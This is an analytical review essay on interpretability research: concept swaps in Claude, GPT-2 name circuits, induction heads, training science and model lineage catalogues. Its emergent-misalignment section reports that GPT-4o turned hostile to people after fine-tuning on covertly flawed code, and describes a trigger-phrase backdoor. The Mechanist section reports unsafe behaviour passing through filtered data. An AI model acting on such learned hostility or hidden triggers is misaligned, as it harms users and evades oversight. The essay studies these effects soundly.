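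The researchers then swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated the experiment on 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step. The answer that matched the new concept became the model's top answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

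Swapping the intermediate concept (the animal) took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer (the number of legs), which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs. A simpler possible explanation is that the "spider" direction contains a little of the answer "8", so the animal swap changes the answer directly, but then both swaps should take effect at about the same depth.

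Gurnee and colleagues also estimated each concept's direction without the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that imply the concept. They split this estimate into a part the lens directions could explain, usually 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Across 90 prompts, swapping the smaller part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The remainder's success rate fell to 6% when they prevented it from affecting the lens directions later in the network. Most of the pattern associated with a concept therefore had little direct influence on the answer, although a probe could presumably have used it to detect the concept.

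Another experiment shows more clearly that a model can contain readable information without using it for a particular task. The model read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task. When the researchers replaced it with "French" in the activations, the model said that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so that task did not depend on the word they had replaced. The researchers tested only eight passages, though the results were nearly the same in all of them.

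The method misses concepts that don't correspond to a single vocabulary item, and it works poorly for small numbers. The researchers also tested whether one swap would change the answers to several questions, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. The swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength.

Anthropic also asked outside experts for comments. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the collection by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a partial replication by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind. He and two junior researchers used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Swaps in multilingual tasks worked, but the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or because the model is weaker.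 On questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The simpler explanation that Gurnee and colleagues had argued against in Claude could therefore still be right for these questions in Qwen. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

Nanda nevertheless finds convincing the main claim that models keep intermediate results in a form many of their parts can use. He says he already expected this, so he needed less evidence than a sceptic would. He recommends the lens mainly for suggesting hypotheses and expects it to produce many false positives.

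His team's own discovery shows how hard it is to interpret steering. When Qwen read ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese phrases meaning "what does this mean". Qwen normally recognised the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but when the team steered it away from these phrases, it praised the egg's nutritional value instead. Across several prompts, this steering made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and rhymes. However, removing the phrases from the activations had little effect, which could mean that Qwen didn't need them or that the removal was incomplete. Nanda calls the results preliminary and warns that steering may simply be breaking the model.

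Nanda argues that even unreliable methods are useful because they can confirm each other. This is right when the methods are likely to fail for different reasons. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they share a weakness, and Nanda notes that the lens and natural language autoencoders both rely on how the model represents its vocabulary.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even careful experiments can leave more than one explanation. For example, a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 could check that at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. It could also detect "only the left" and "only the right" separately and combine the results. Both procedures give the same outputs, so we would have to look inside the network to tell which one it uses.

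Looking inside a network may not be enough to establish how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions like this one and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits (subsets of a network's parts and connections) could reproduce the same behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the same network in causal tests.

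*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper argues that researchers should treat claims about a model's mechanisms as statistical claims about causes. It also argues that AI's problem is more fundamental than the salmon study's, because correcting for chance isn't enough when the record of a model's computation fits several explanations.

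When several explanations fit the same evidence, the usual response is to require more kinds of evidence, and Méloux and colleagues mention a framework that does this. For instance, an explanation might have to predict both the model's behaviour on new inputs and the effects of changes to its internals. This would rule out some candidates, though perhaps not all. A developer may not need a unique explanation. If two explanations predict the same result for a planned repair, the developer can use either. If they predict different results, the developer can test the repair on a copy of the model first. The lack of a unique explanation is a bigger problem for someone who wants to know how the model will behave in situations that nobody can test beforehand.

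### Automating the search

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does this kind of research with little human help. A person chooses the topic and the standards for success. One agent proposes hypotheses, using a database of about 13,000 studies of how AI models work. Another designs and runs experiments with a library of 32 methods, including probing, sparse autoencoders, patching and steering. A third checks the data and results, and tests whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models. A fourth uses a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to help decide what to revise.

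Wang and colleagues tested Mechanist's experimental work by giving it claims from 16 recent papers, without the papers or their code. Three human experts and two language models rated its attempts to reproduce the findings. The human experts gave it between 83% and 92% for its use of data, design and execution of experiments, and analysis of results, about 9% to 13% higher than they gave Claude Code, a general programming agent.

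This is good evidence that Mechanist can carry out a reasonable experiment when someone tells it what to look for. But all the claims came from published papers, so most were probably true. A harder test would include false claims, to see whether the system rejects them. The evidence that it can generate good hypotheses is weaker, because only a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored them for novelty, impact and testability.

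Its most detailed discovery concerns beliefs. Suppose a prompt says that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is really in New Jersey. A model should be able to report both James's belief and the truth. In Pythia-1B, a small open-weight model, Mechanist identified attention heads, the components that move information between words, that seemed to handle the two questions separately. Switching them off had these effects on accuracy:

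| Heads switched off | What James believes | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| One "attributed belief" head | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The "personal belief" heads | 1.00 | 0.21 |

Switching off random heads made little difference, and Pythia's general ability to predict text barely changed in any of these tests. The selected heads clearly matter for the two questions, but the results don't prove that they represent beliefs. One head may copy an answer from the prompt, while the others favour facts learned in training. Without the heads that favour facts, Pythia would then nearly always repeat "Los Angeles", which is right for the question about James but wrong for the one about the real location. Researchers could test this by putting a false answer in the prompt without saying that anyone believes it.

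Mechanist also strengthened the relevant heads while the models ran. The net gain in accuracy was 15.3% for a Pythia model with 410 million weights, 8.8% for one with a billion, and 3.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The gain shrank as the models grew, and all three are small by current standards, so there is little reason to expect much benefit in larger models.

Another, potentially more worrying finding is that a model may learn unsafe behaviour from training data that was judged safe. Mechanist trained a "teacher" model to give unsafe laboratory advice, collected its answers to other questions, and kept only those that GPT-4o judged safe. A "student" model fine-tuned on these answers then gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of laboratory questions with images, compared with 18.3% for a student trained on answers from a normal teacher. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The conclusion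 that safe data passed on unsafe behaviour depends on GPT-4o having caught every unsafe answer. The paper also identifies the teacher as Qwen3.5-9B in the main text but as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the appendix. This matters because the teacher and student start from the same model in the standard version of the experiment.

In a final case, Mechanist used a chosen feature to steer Evo2, a model that generates DNA sequences, towards proteins with more helices (spiral sections of the protein's structure). Over 900 sequences, the average predicted helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering with a random feature gave 43.2%. This comparison makes it likely that the chosen feature is related to helices. Stronger steering raised the helical content further but left many sequences without a valid stretch of protein-coding DNA. The structures are computer predictions, so researchers would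 have to make the proteins to confirm the result. To find out whether Evo2 itself relies on the feature, they would have to remove it while the model generates DNA normally.

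## Do findings about one model hold for others?

Gurnee and colleagues changed Claude's answer by swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model, but Nanda's team could reproduce only some of the Claude results in Qwen. Most research on the insides of models faces this difficulty, because researchers study one set of weights in detail and then want to draw conclusions about language models in general.

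### The argument from single patients

Biecek and colleagues use examples from neuroscience to defend studying individual models closely. The best known is the patient H.M. In 1953, a surgeon removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could hardly form new memories of facts or events, although he could still hold a conversation and learn new motor skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner studied him and showed that the hippocampus is essential for some kinds of memory but not for others.

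In 1986, the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza argued that studies of single patients can reveal more than studies of groups, because averaging over patients with different kinds of damage can hide what is wrong with each of them. Suppose five patients can read familiar words but not invented ones, and five others can read invented words but not irregular familiar ones like "yacht". The group averages 50% on invented words and 50% on irregular ones, which suggests a general weakness in reading that none of the patients has. The individual results suggest that people have two ways of reading, either of which can fail on its own.

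Averages can mislead in the same way with models. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples. Kangaslahti and colleagues found that a model's average prediction error can fall smoothly during training while particular skills improve in sudden jumps. Zhao and colleagues found that training runs that differ only in their random choices can form separate clusters that generalise differently to new data. The average of these clusters may not describe any of the runs.

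The comparison with patients fails in two ways. First, researchers can copy a model, alter the copy and run it again as often as they like. They can switch part of a model off and on and compare its answers to the same 100,000 sentences, whereas Milner couldn't restore H.M.'s hippocampus to see whether his memory returned. Evidence about a single model can therefore be much stronger than evidence about a single patient.

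Findings about one model are harder to generalise than findings about one person's brain. Neuroscientists could learn about other people from the patient H.M. because human brains have largely the same structure. Two models may differ in design, size and training data, so AI researchers have to test the similarity that neuroscientists could mostly assume. Biecek and colleagues write that audits of individual models "generalise to a wider understanding of complex models", but H.M.'s case can't establish this.

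### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

The classic study of a single language model is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It tried to explain how GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, continues a text like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

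The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They took one attention head at a time and replaced its activations with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change affect only the output, or only a later head they had already identified, and measured how far the preference for "Mary" fell. This technique, called path patching, led them to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. The main steps are:

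1. Some heads detect that "John" has already appeared and pass on its position.
2. Other heads use this information to make the final heads pay less attention to "John".
3. The final heads, called name movers, copy the name that still has their attention, which is "Mary".

Wang and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. The first test was for faithfulness, or whether the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. When they replaced the activations of every head outside the circuit with averages that carried no information about the right name, the preference for "Mary" was still 3.10 logits, or 87% of the original. The second test was for minimality, or whether every head in the circuit matters. Every head passed, though some made a difference of only about 1%.

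The third test was completeness, which requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. If it does, then removing the same heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M should have similar effects. In symbols,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K, where F is the average preference for the right name. Randomly chosen sets of heads passed this test. But when the researchers searched for the worst possible set, the difference reached 3.09 logits, almost as much as the model's whole preference. The model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out.

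Faithfulness isn't enough, because a circuit can closely match the whole model's performance while omitting heads that matter when others fail. When the team switched off all the name movers, performance fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. A simpler circuit without them came within 0.1 logits of the whole model's performance, closer than the full circuit did.

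The explanation that GPT-2 relies on detecting the repeated name also predicted that repeating both names would cause errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases where GPT-2 favored the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the added length didn't cause the errors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, but a successful prediction about new sentences is still better evidence than a good fit to the old ones.

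Even a model's success rate can depend on the study. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets only 79.7% of such sentences right. This may not conflict with the result from Wang and colleagues, who checked only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John". In their tests, the right name had an average probability of just 49%, so the later study would have counted more answers as wrong if it required the right name to be the most likely of all possible next words.

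### What the Sybil audit can tell us about other models

Sobieski and colleagues audited Sybil, a lung cancer model, using only its inputs and outputs. They separated its predicted risk into contributions from the lung nodules and from the rest of the scan. Sybil correctly gave a high risk to one patient with cancer, which an ordinary test would count as a success, but almost all of that risk came from the rest of the scan. Each nodule by itself lowered the risk, and an interaction between the nodules cancelled this effect. In a patient without cancer, most of the predicted risk came from one nodule at first, but over three years of scans it shifted to another nodule and the first contributed little.

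Earlier group studies had shown little sign of such faults. *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) reports that Sybil performed well on data from hospitals in the United States and Taiwan. As Caramazza's argument would suggest, a model can perform well on average and still rely on a faulty reason in an individual case.

Sobieski and colleagues could use the same method on commercial models whose weights are secret, but their findings about Sybil don't transfer as easily as the method. A model trained on other hospitals' scans might be unaffected by ECG electrodes, which raised Sybil's risk estimate for one patient, but rely on something else.

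Knowing what causes a fault in one model would make it easier to predict which others share it. Sobieski and colleagues suspect that Sybil responds weakly to cancerous nodules near the edge of the lung because of zero-padding, a common technique in which a network adds zeros around the border of an image. If they are right, other networks that use zero-padding may have the same weakness. But the edge of the lung is usually some distance from the edge of the scan, and part of the lung's edge lies beside the heart, near the middle. Padding should affect nodules near the outer chest wall more than those beside the heart, so comparing Sybil's responses to the two groups would help test the explanation.

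### Other sizes and stages of training

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the GPT-2 explanation applies to Pythia, a family of open models. Pythia suits this work because its developers released 154 checkpoints, or saved copies, from each model's training. The team looked for circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. One was the task with Mary and John. In another, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

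For the names task, the team worked out the circuit in a model with 160 million weights, then checked whether the same steps mattered at other checkpoints and in larger models. For each step, they divided the effect of disabling the relevant heads by the effect of disabling every component that could influence the next step. This ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the answer. It changed little once the circuit had formed.

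The individual heads changed much more. One head in the smallest of these models began copying names after about 4 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of training and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over. The model still had heads that copied the remaining name when training ended at 300 billion tokens, but the claim that this particular head copies names was true for only a short part of training.

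The method also varied somewhat between models. The 160-million-weight model didn't use the heads that directly detect repeated names, though larger ones did. Heads that reduce the score of names already in the text helped Pythia choose correctly, but in GPT-2 they made the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, and found signs of more complex behaviour.

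These results support general claims about simple tasks, but such claims are less useful for repairing a particular model. A developer who wants to disable the name-copying heads in a checkpoint has to know which heads they are. Tigges and colleagues also note that the Pythia models share a design and training setup, and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### Repeated searches and repeated training

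Circuits found in two models can differ because the models differ or because the search was unreliable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examines this problem in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Its three independent searches covered five kinds of input. About 1% of the connections that appeared for only one kind of input turned up in all three searches, compared with 57% to 82% of those that appeared for all five kinds. The 57% figure was for the largest model.

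The connections common to all five kinds of input, used alone, gave the correct answer 72% to 107% as much probability as the full circuit did. A researcher who compared two full circuits might therefore report many differences that would disappear in another search. The common connections are a better basis for comparison, although they probably recur partly because their large effects make them easier to find.

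*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how models distinguish living from non-living things. It covers GPT-2 and newer models with 3 to 4 billion weights from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Repeated searches with different examples and random seeds (the numbers that set a program's random choices) found circuits with at least 80% overlap. When the researchers disabled the 20 highest-ranked parts, accuracy fell to between 2% and 11%, whereas disabling comparison sets left it above 80%. So the same search can find important parts in several models. But the seeds changed only the search, not the models' training, so the overlap doesn't show whether retraining would produce the same circuit.

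To find that out, researchers have to train the same design on the same data with different seeds, which determine, for instance, a model's starting weights. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) compares nine such runs of Pythia-14M, a very small model, by following the attention heads that help it choose between meanings of an ambiguous word. According to Biderman and colleagues, Rivière and Trott found that the layers containing the most important of these heads varied from run to run. As with the checkpoints, a head's location is less stable than its function.

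*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports more agreement on a larger scale. Its maps of how a model's parts respond to different kinds of text had the same broad shape in four training runs. But four runs are too few to show that exceptions are rare. If half of all possible runs lacked this structure, four random runs would still all have it about 6% of the time.

*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) explains why this matters for science as well as engineering. Suppose researchers train a model on medical data and find a circuit that predicts a disease. They might hope the circuit reflects how the disease works. If another run on the same data produces a different circuit, the first one may reflect only random choices in training. Doctors would need better evidence before using the first circuit to explain the disease.

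### Induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-4

Biecek and colleagues offer induction heads as an example of knowledge that outlasts a benchmark. They say that researchers discovered these heads in GPT-2 and that the discovery is still relevant to understanding GPT-4, unlike the benchmarks GPT-2 did well on in 2019. They cite *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), but that paper doesn't support the claim as written.

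An induction head helps a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story, the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". In the simplest version, an earlier head marks each word with the word before it. The induction head then finds the word marked "Mrs", which is "Dursley", and raises its score.

Researchers at Anthropic first described induction heads in small models with two layers. Olsson and colleagues then studied 34 of the company's models, with up to 13 billion weights. They didn't study GPT-2, or GPT-4, which came out a year later. They mention evidence that some induction heads in GPT-2 use a different mechanism, which relies on the positions of words. Wang and colleagues found induction heads in GPT-2 small, but in the names task these heads help to identify the repeated name, which isn't the job that Olsson and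 colleagues describe.

Olsson and colleagues studied whether induction heads cause in-context learning, which they define as better prediction later in a text than near its beginning. They compared the prediction error at the 50th and 500th tokens. Early in training, the gap suddenly grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats, the unit of prediction error. With a gap of 0.4, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed at the same time as the gap grew. Models with only one layer showed neither change, presumably because a normal induction head needs a second head in an earlier layer.

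The researchers tested this by changing the design of the models. An attention head decides where to look by comparing the current token with a "key" for each earlier one. They replaced each key kⱼ with a mixture of it and the key before it:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

The model learns the value of s, which lies between 0 and 1. A single head can then access what came before each token without relying on another layer. With this change, one-layer models learned from context too, and deeper models did so earlier in training. The researchers also disabled induction heads in small finished models, which removed much of their in-context learning. They had no such results for their largest models, so they graded their evidence separately for each type of model. The attention-only models in the table lack the layers that process each token separately.

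| Claim | Small attention-only models | Other small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, from correlations and the known mechanism |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, from correlations |

Later work supports part of the broader claim. Tigges and colleagues found that induction heads appear in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, close to when they appear in Anthropic's models. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that they form more slowly when models train on longer texts. Biderman and colleagues cite Yin and Steinhardt's finding that a model relies less on induction heads for a task as it memorises the task.

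Induction heads recur across models, so GPT-4 plausibly has them too, but researchers haven't confirmed this, and outsiders can't inspect its weights to check. Even if GPT-4 has induction heads, they may account for only a small part of its behaviour.

### Explaining how training produces a behaviour

In a paper accepted by the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, Biderman and colleagues argue that studying finished models can't be enough for a science of AI. They describe a finished model as a snapshot of a process. They say scientists should ask why a model developed a behaviour, because an answer about the training process could apply to every model that process produces.

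The paper's title comes from a film-making phrase for leaving problems to be fixed after shooting. OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 mostly drew white men for words like "CEO", so the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests. The pictures became more varied, but the model was as biased as before.

They also give an example in which research on finished models was misleading. Some neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class of picture, such as dogs, and researchers hoped these neurons would explain the classifiers' decisions. Leavitt and Morcos found that such neurons harm performance. Ranadive and colleagues then found that they emerge early in training and remain as leftovers.

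Biderman and colleagues propose three tests of progress, each harder than the one before. The first is to predict a model's properties before training ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already forecast a model's average prediction error from its size and computing budget, but predicting specific behaviour is harder. One group predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text that appeared late in training. Its first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Without training a large model, nobody can yet reliably predict which passages it will memorise.

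The second test is to intervene during training when something goes wrong. Chen and colleagues noticed that language models suddenly develop an internal representation of grammatical structure shortly before they improve at grammar. By changing when this representation appeared, they confirmed that it led to the improvement.

The third test is to design training that reliably produces a chosen property. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to show women in each profession in the same proportions as US employment statistics. Matching those proportions in the training images doesn't achieve this, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that does.

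Passing these tests wouldn't prove that researchers understand training, as Biderman and colleagues acknowledge. A developer could pass by fitting a curve to past results, or by trying thousands of recipes until one worked, without knowing why it worked. The tests are still useful because an explanation of training can fail them. An explanation that predicts nothing about the next model is hard to distinguish from one made up after the fact.

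The best reply to their position is that people already depend on finished models. Biecek and colleagues report that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, and they complain that researchers lose interest in a model once a better one appears, even while millions of people still use it. Most companies keep their training data secret and don't release checkpoints, so outside researchers can't replay the training. They can still test a model's behaviour and, if its weights are public, examine its internals. A hospital that has installed a faulty classifier needs to know now when it fails, whether or not anyone can explain how training caused the fault.

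Biderman and colleagues accept that explaining a finished model's answers is useful to companies, but they consider it scientifically limited. This is too dismissive of work like Wang and colleagues' study of GPT-2 small. Tigges and colleagues could follow the names circuit through training only because Wang and colleagues had already described it in one finished model. Biderman and colleagues are right, however, that a description of one model doesn't explain why the circuit developed or show whether another training run would produce it.

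### Emergent misalignment

Even a small amount of further training can make a finding out of date. For example, in an experiment on what they called emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

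The researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave answers hostile to people or otherwise harmful about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same flawed code when users in the examples requested it for a computer security class. So the flawed code alone can't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant secretly harms its user.

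Other groups have since reproduced the effect and begun to explain it. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models from several developers, some with only half a billion weights, on bad medical advice and other kinds of data. In a related study, they found a direction in the activations of one fine-tuned model. Removing it from other versions of the same model, including some fine-tuned on different data, greatly reduced the harmful answers, so some findings carry over between versions. Researchers at OpenAI found internal features associated with harmful characters that strengthened or weakened the effect, and they largely reversed it with a few hundred harmless training examples.

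These experiments show why researchers need to name the exact version of a model when they report a finding. The claim "GPT-4o answers these questions harmlessly" was true of the original weights but false of the fine-tuned ones, though someone might call both models GPT-4o. A company can also replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Researchers who record only that name may later be unable to tell whether a replication failed because the finding was wrong or because the model was different.

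Stating the model's version may still not be enough. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write flawed code only when a request contained a trigger phrase. The trained model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, mostly when the phrase was present. Its weights were the same with or without the phrase, so a report on this model would also need to state which inputs the researchers tested.

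### The case for studying populations

Some researchers prefer to study many models less closely. They can argue that the details of one model are often accidents, and that the model may be obsolete by the time anyone understands it. Studying many models can separate these accidents from regularities that will still matter for the next model. The benchmark research that Hardt defends has this advantage, since the ranking of network designs on ImageNet held up when researchers trained them again on different data.

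Population studies can also examine mechanisms. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Li and colleagues, who trained hundreds of small models and compared their attention patterns with their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Certain patterns correlated with certain ways of generalising. Researchers could not have learned this from one model, which has only one combination of pattern and behaviour. They could alter the pattern in that model, but they still wouldn't know which patterns training usually produces.

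Studying many training runs also helps researchers find exceptions. If one run in ten lacks a mechanism, nine independent runs will all have it about 39% of the time, and researchers may wrongly conclude that it is universal. With a hundred runs, the chance of missing the exception is less than one in 30,000. But training a hundred copies is affordable only for small models, and the results may not apply to the largest ones.

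Comparing models that different companies have released is cheaper, but the models aren't independent. Developers fine-tune one another's models and train on much of the same web text. If ten models fine-tuned from the same model share a fault, they may all have got it from that model, so the fault is much weaker evidence of a general tendency than it would be in ten models trained separately.

As Biecek and colleagues acknowledge, neuroscientists eventually used both single cases, to suggest hypotheses, and group studies, to test how widely those hypotheses held. Combining the two also makes sense for general claims about language models. But an audit of one widely used model, such as Sybil, is useful even if its findings don't apply to other models.

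## How can datasets, models and test results be catalogued?

To tell whether models inherited a shared fault, researchers need a record of which model came from which, but most public models don't have one. Test results have a similar problem. To use a reported score of 48.8%, for example, a later researcher has to know which versions of which model and test it refers to, who ran the test and how, what the model was made from, and whether the licences permit the planned use.

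### Datasets

Researchers have worked longer on such records for datasets than for test results. In 2021, Gebru and colleagues published a template for datasheets, in which the makers of a dataset explain why they created it, what it contains, how they collected and labelled it, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it. If the X-ray collection used to train the flawed COVID-19 classifiers had come with a datasheet, users could have learned from it that the positive and negative images came from different sources.

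A datasheet is written in prose, so a person has to read it. Croissant, a format released in 2024, puts part of that information into a form that software can read. A Croissant file lists a dataset's files, the meaning of each field and the licence, so a program can load the data without custom code. OpenML, an older online platform, also connects datasets to results. Each OpenML task fixes what a model has to predict, how to divide the data into training and test parts, and how to score the predictions. Results uploaded for the same task therefore come from the same test.

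The best-known general standard for scientific data is the FAIR principles of 2016, which require data to be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A dataset should have a permanent identifier and a searchable description, be available by a standard route, use shared formats and terms, and come with a licence and a clear history. The data doesn't have to be public. A hospital can make researchers apply for patient scans and still follow the principles if it explains how to apply. The principles don't guarantee good data. Even if the X-ray collection had met all four requirements, the models would still have learned to recognise the lettering.

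### Model cards

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed a similar document for models, called a model card. It describes what a model is for, how well it performs (including on different groups of people), and what could go wrong. Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models, displays a text file that it also calls a model card, but uploaders decide what to include and many write nothing.

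In 2025, when Hugging Face had about 1.5 million models, more than half had no card, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025). Fewer than 30% named their parent model, fewer than 15% reported an accuracy, and only 8% included licence details. The exact share without a card is unclear, because the paper elsewhere gives it as over 60%, citing earlier papers including *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024). The 2024 paper's figure of over 60% is for models with no information about their parent, which a model can lack even if it has a card, so the lower figure is safer. People were adding over 100,000 models a month, so all these shares may have changed since.

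### The Model Atlas

Horwitz and colleagues want to record all these models in one graph, the Model Atlas. Each node is a model at one point in its training, so two checkpoints from the same training run are separate nodes. An edge is an arrow from one model to another, and it means that someone changed the first model's weights to make the second. A node's attributes include the model's accuracy, upload date and licence, and an edge's include the type of change, the training data and the settings.

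Here is an invented family of six models:

| Model | Parent | What someone did to the parent's weights | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | None | – | 42 |
| Chat | Base | Fine-tuned them on conversations | 50 |
| Chat-4bit | Chat | Quantised them (stored them less precisely to save memory) | 49 |
| Legal | Chat | Fine-tuned them on court judgments | Unknown |
| Code | Base | Fine-tuned them on programs | 40 |
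| Mix | Chat and Code | Merged the two sets of weights | Unknown |

Suppose the conversations used to train Chat turn out to include private messages. The graph shows that Chat-4bit, Legal and Mix also need checking, while Base and Code don't. Mix has two parents, so the family isn't a tree.

Among 314,000 models in the small documented part of the atlas, over 96% of the vision models were one step from an original model, compared with 55% of the language models. More than 5% of the language models were at least five steps away, so they have much longer histories to trace. For half of the models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. A fault in such a model could affect far more people than download it directly.

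### Estimating missing scores from relatives

Horwitz and colleagues fill in a missing score by looking at the model's nearest relatives. They count the edges on the shortest path between two models, ignoring the direction of the arrows, and average the scores of the k nearest models whose scores are known:

estimate = (s₁ + … + s_k)/k

In the invented family, Legal's nearest relative is Chat, one step away, so with k = 1 the estimate is 50. Base and Chat-4bit are both two steps away, so with k = 3 the estimate is (50 + 42 + 49)/3 = 47.

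The researchers tested this on 17,500 descendants of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model. Only 300 of them had a known score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A baseline that ignored the graph was wrong by 8.5 points on average. Using the nearest relative reduced the average error to 3.2 points, and using five relatives reduced it to 3.1. The estimates from five relatives had a correlation of 0.89 with the known scores. The root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, was 4.8 points, so some estimates were much further off than the average.

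This is a good result for such a simple method, but the test could only include models with known scores, fewer than 2% of the family. People who publish scores may build different kinds of models from people who don't. A small language model extracted the scores from model cards, so some may be wrong or misread. If uploaders copied a parent's card and its scores, related models would appear more alike than they are. The paper reports a similar improvement on another benchmark, HellaSwag, but all the error figures for it are suspiciously round.

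Horwitz and colleagues fill in other missing attributes by grouping siblings that have no descendants and giving each model the most common value in its group. This raised the accuracy of guesses about licences from 49% to 85%. Such guesses are useful for searching a website, but a company can't treat them as permission to use a model.

The larger risk is that people will stop testing properties they can estimate. In the emergent misalignment experiment, for example, an estimate based on the original GPT-4o would have missed the harmful answers given by the version fine-tuned on flawed code. Estimates based on related models can help researchers decide which models to test first, but a catalogue should label them as estimates so that nobody mistakes them for measurements.

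### Recovering lineage from weights

When nobody has recorded a model's parent, the weights may reveal it. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a model remains close to its parent. For models u and v with L layers, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen calculate the distance

D(u, v) = (‖u₁ − v₁‖ + … + ‖u_L − v_L‖)/L

where ‖u₁ − v₁‖ is the ordinary straight-line distance between the weights of the two first layers. In a family of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between models.

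For example, suppose three models each have one layer and two weights. Base has weights (1.0, 2.0), Chat has (1.1, 2.1) and Legal has (1.1, 2.3). The distance is 0.14 between Base and Chat, 0.20 between Chat and Legal, and 0.32 between Base and Legal. Joining the closest pairs gives the chain Base–Chat–Legal. But distance is the same in both directions, so Legal could equally be the original and Base its grandchild.

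To find the direction, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen use kurtosis, a statistic that is higher when a set of numbers has more extreme values. They found that the kurtosis of a model's weights tends to rise during initial, general training and fall during specialised fine-tuning. So if both models come from the fine-tuning stage, the one with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent. An algorithm then connects the whole family using the set of arrows with the lowest total distance, including a penalty for each arrow whose direction contradicts the kurtosis.

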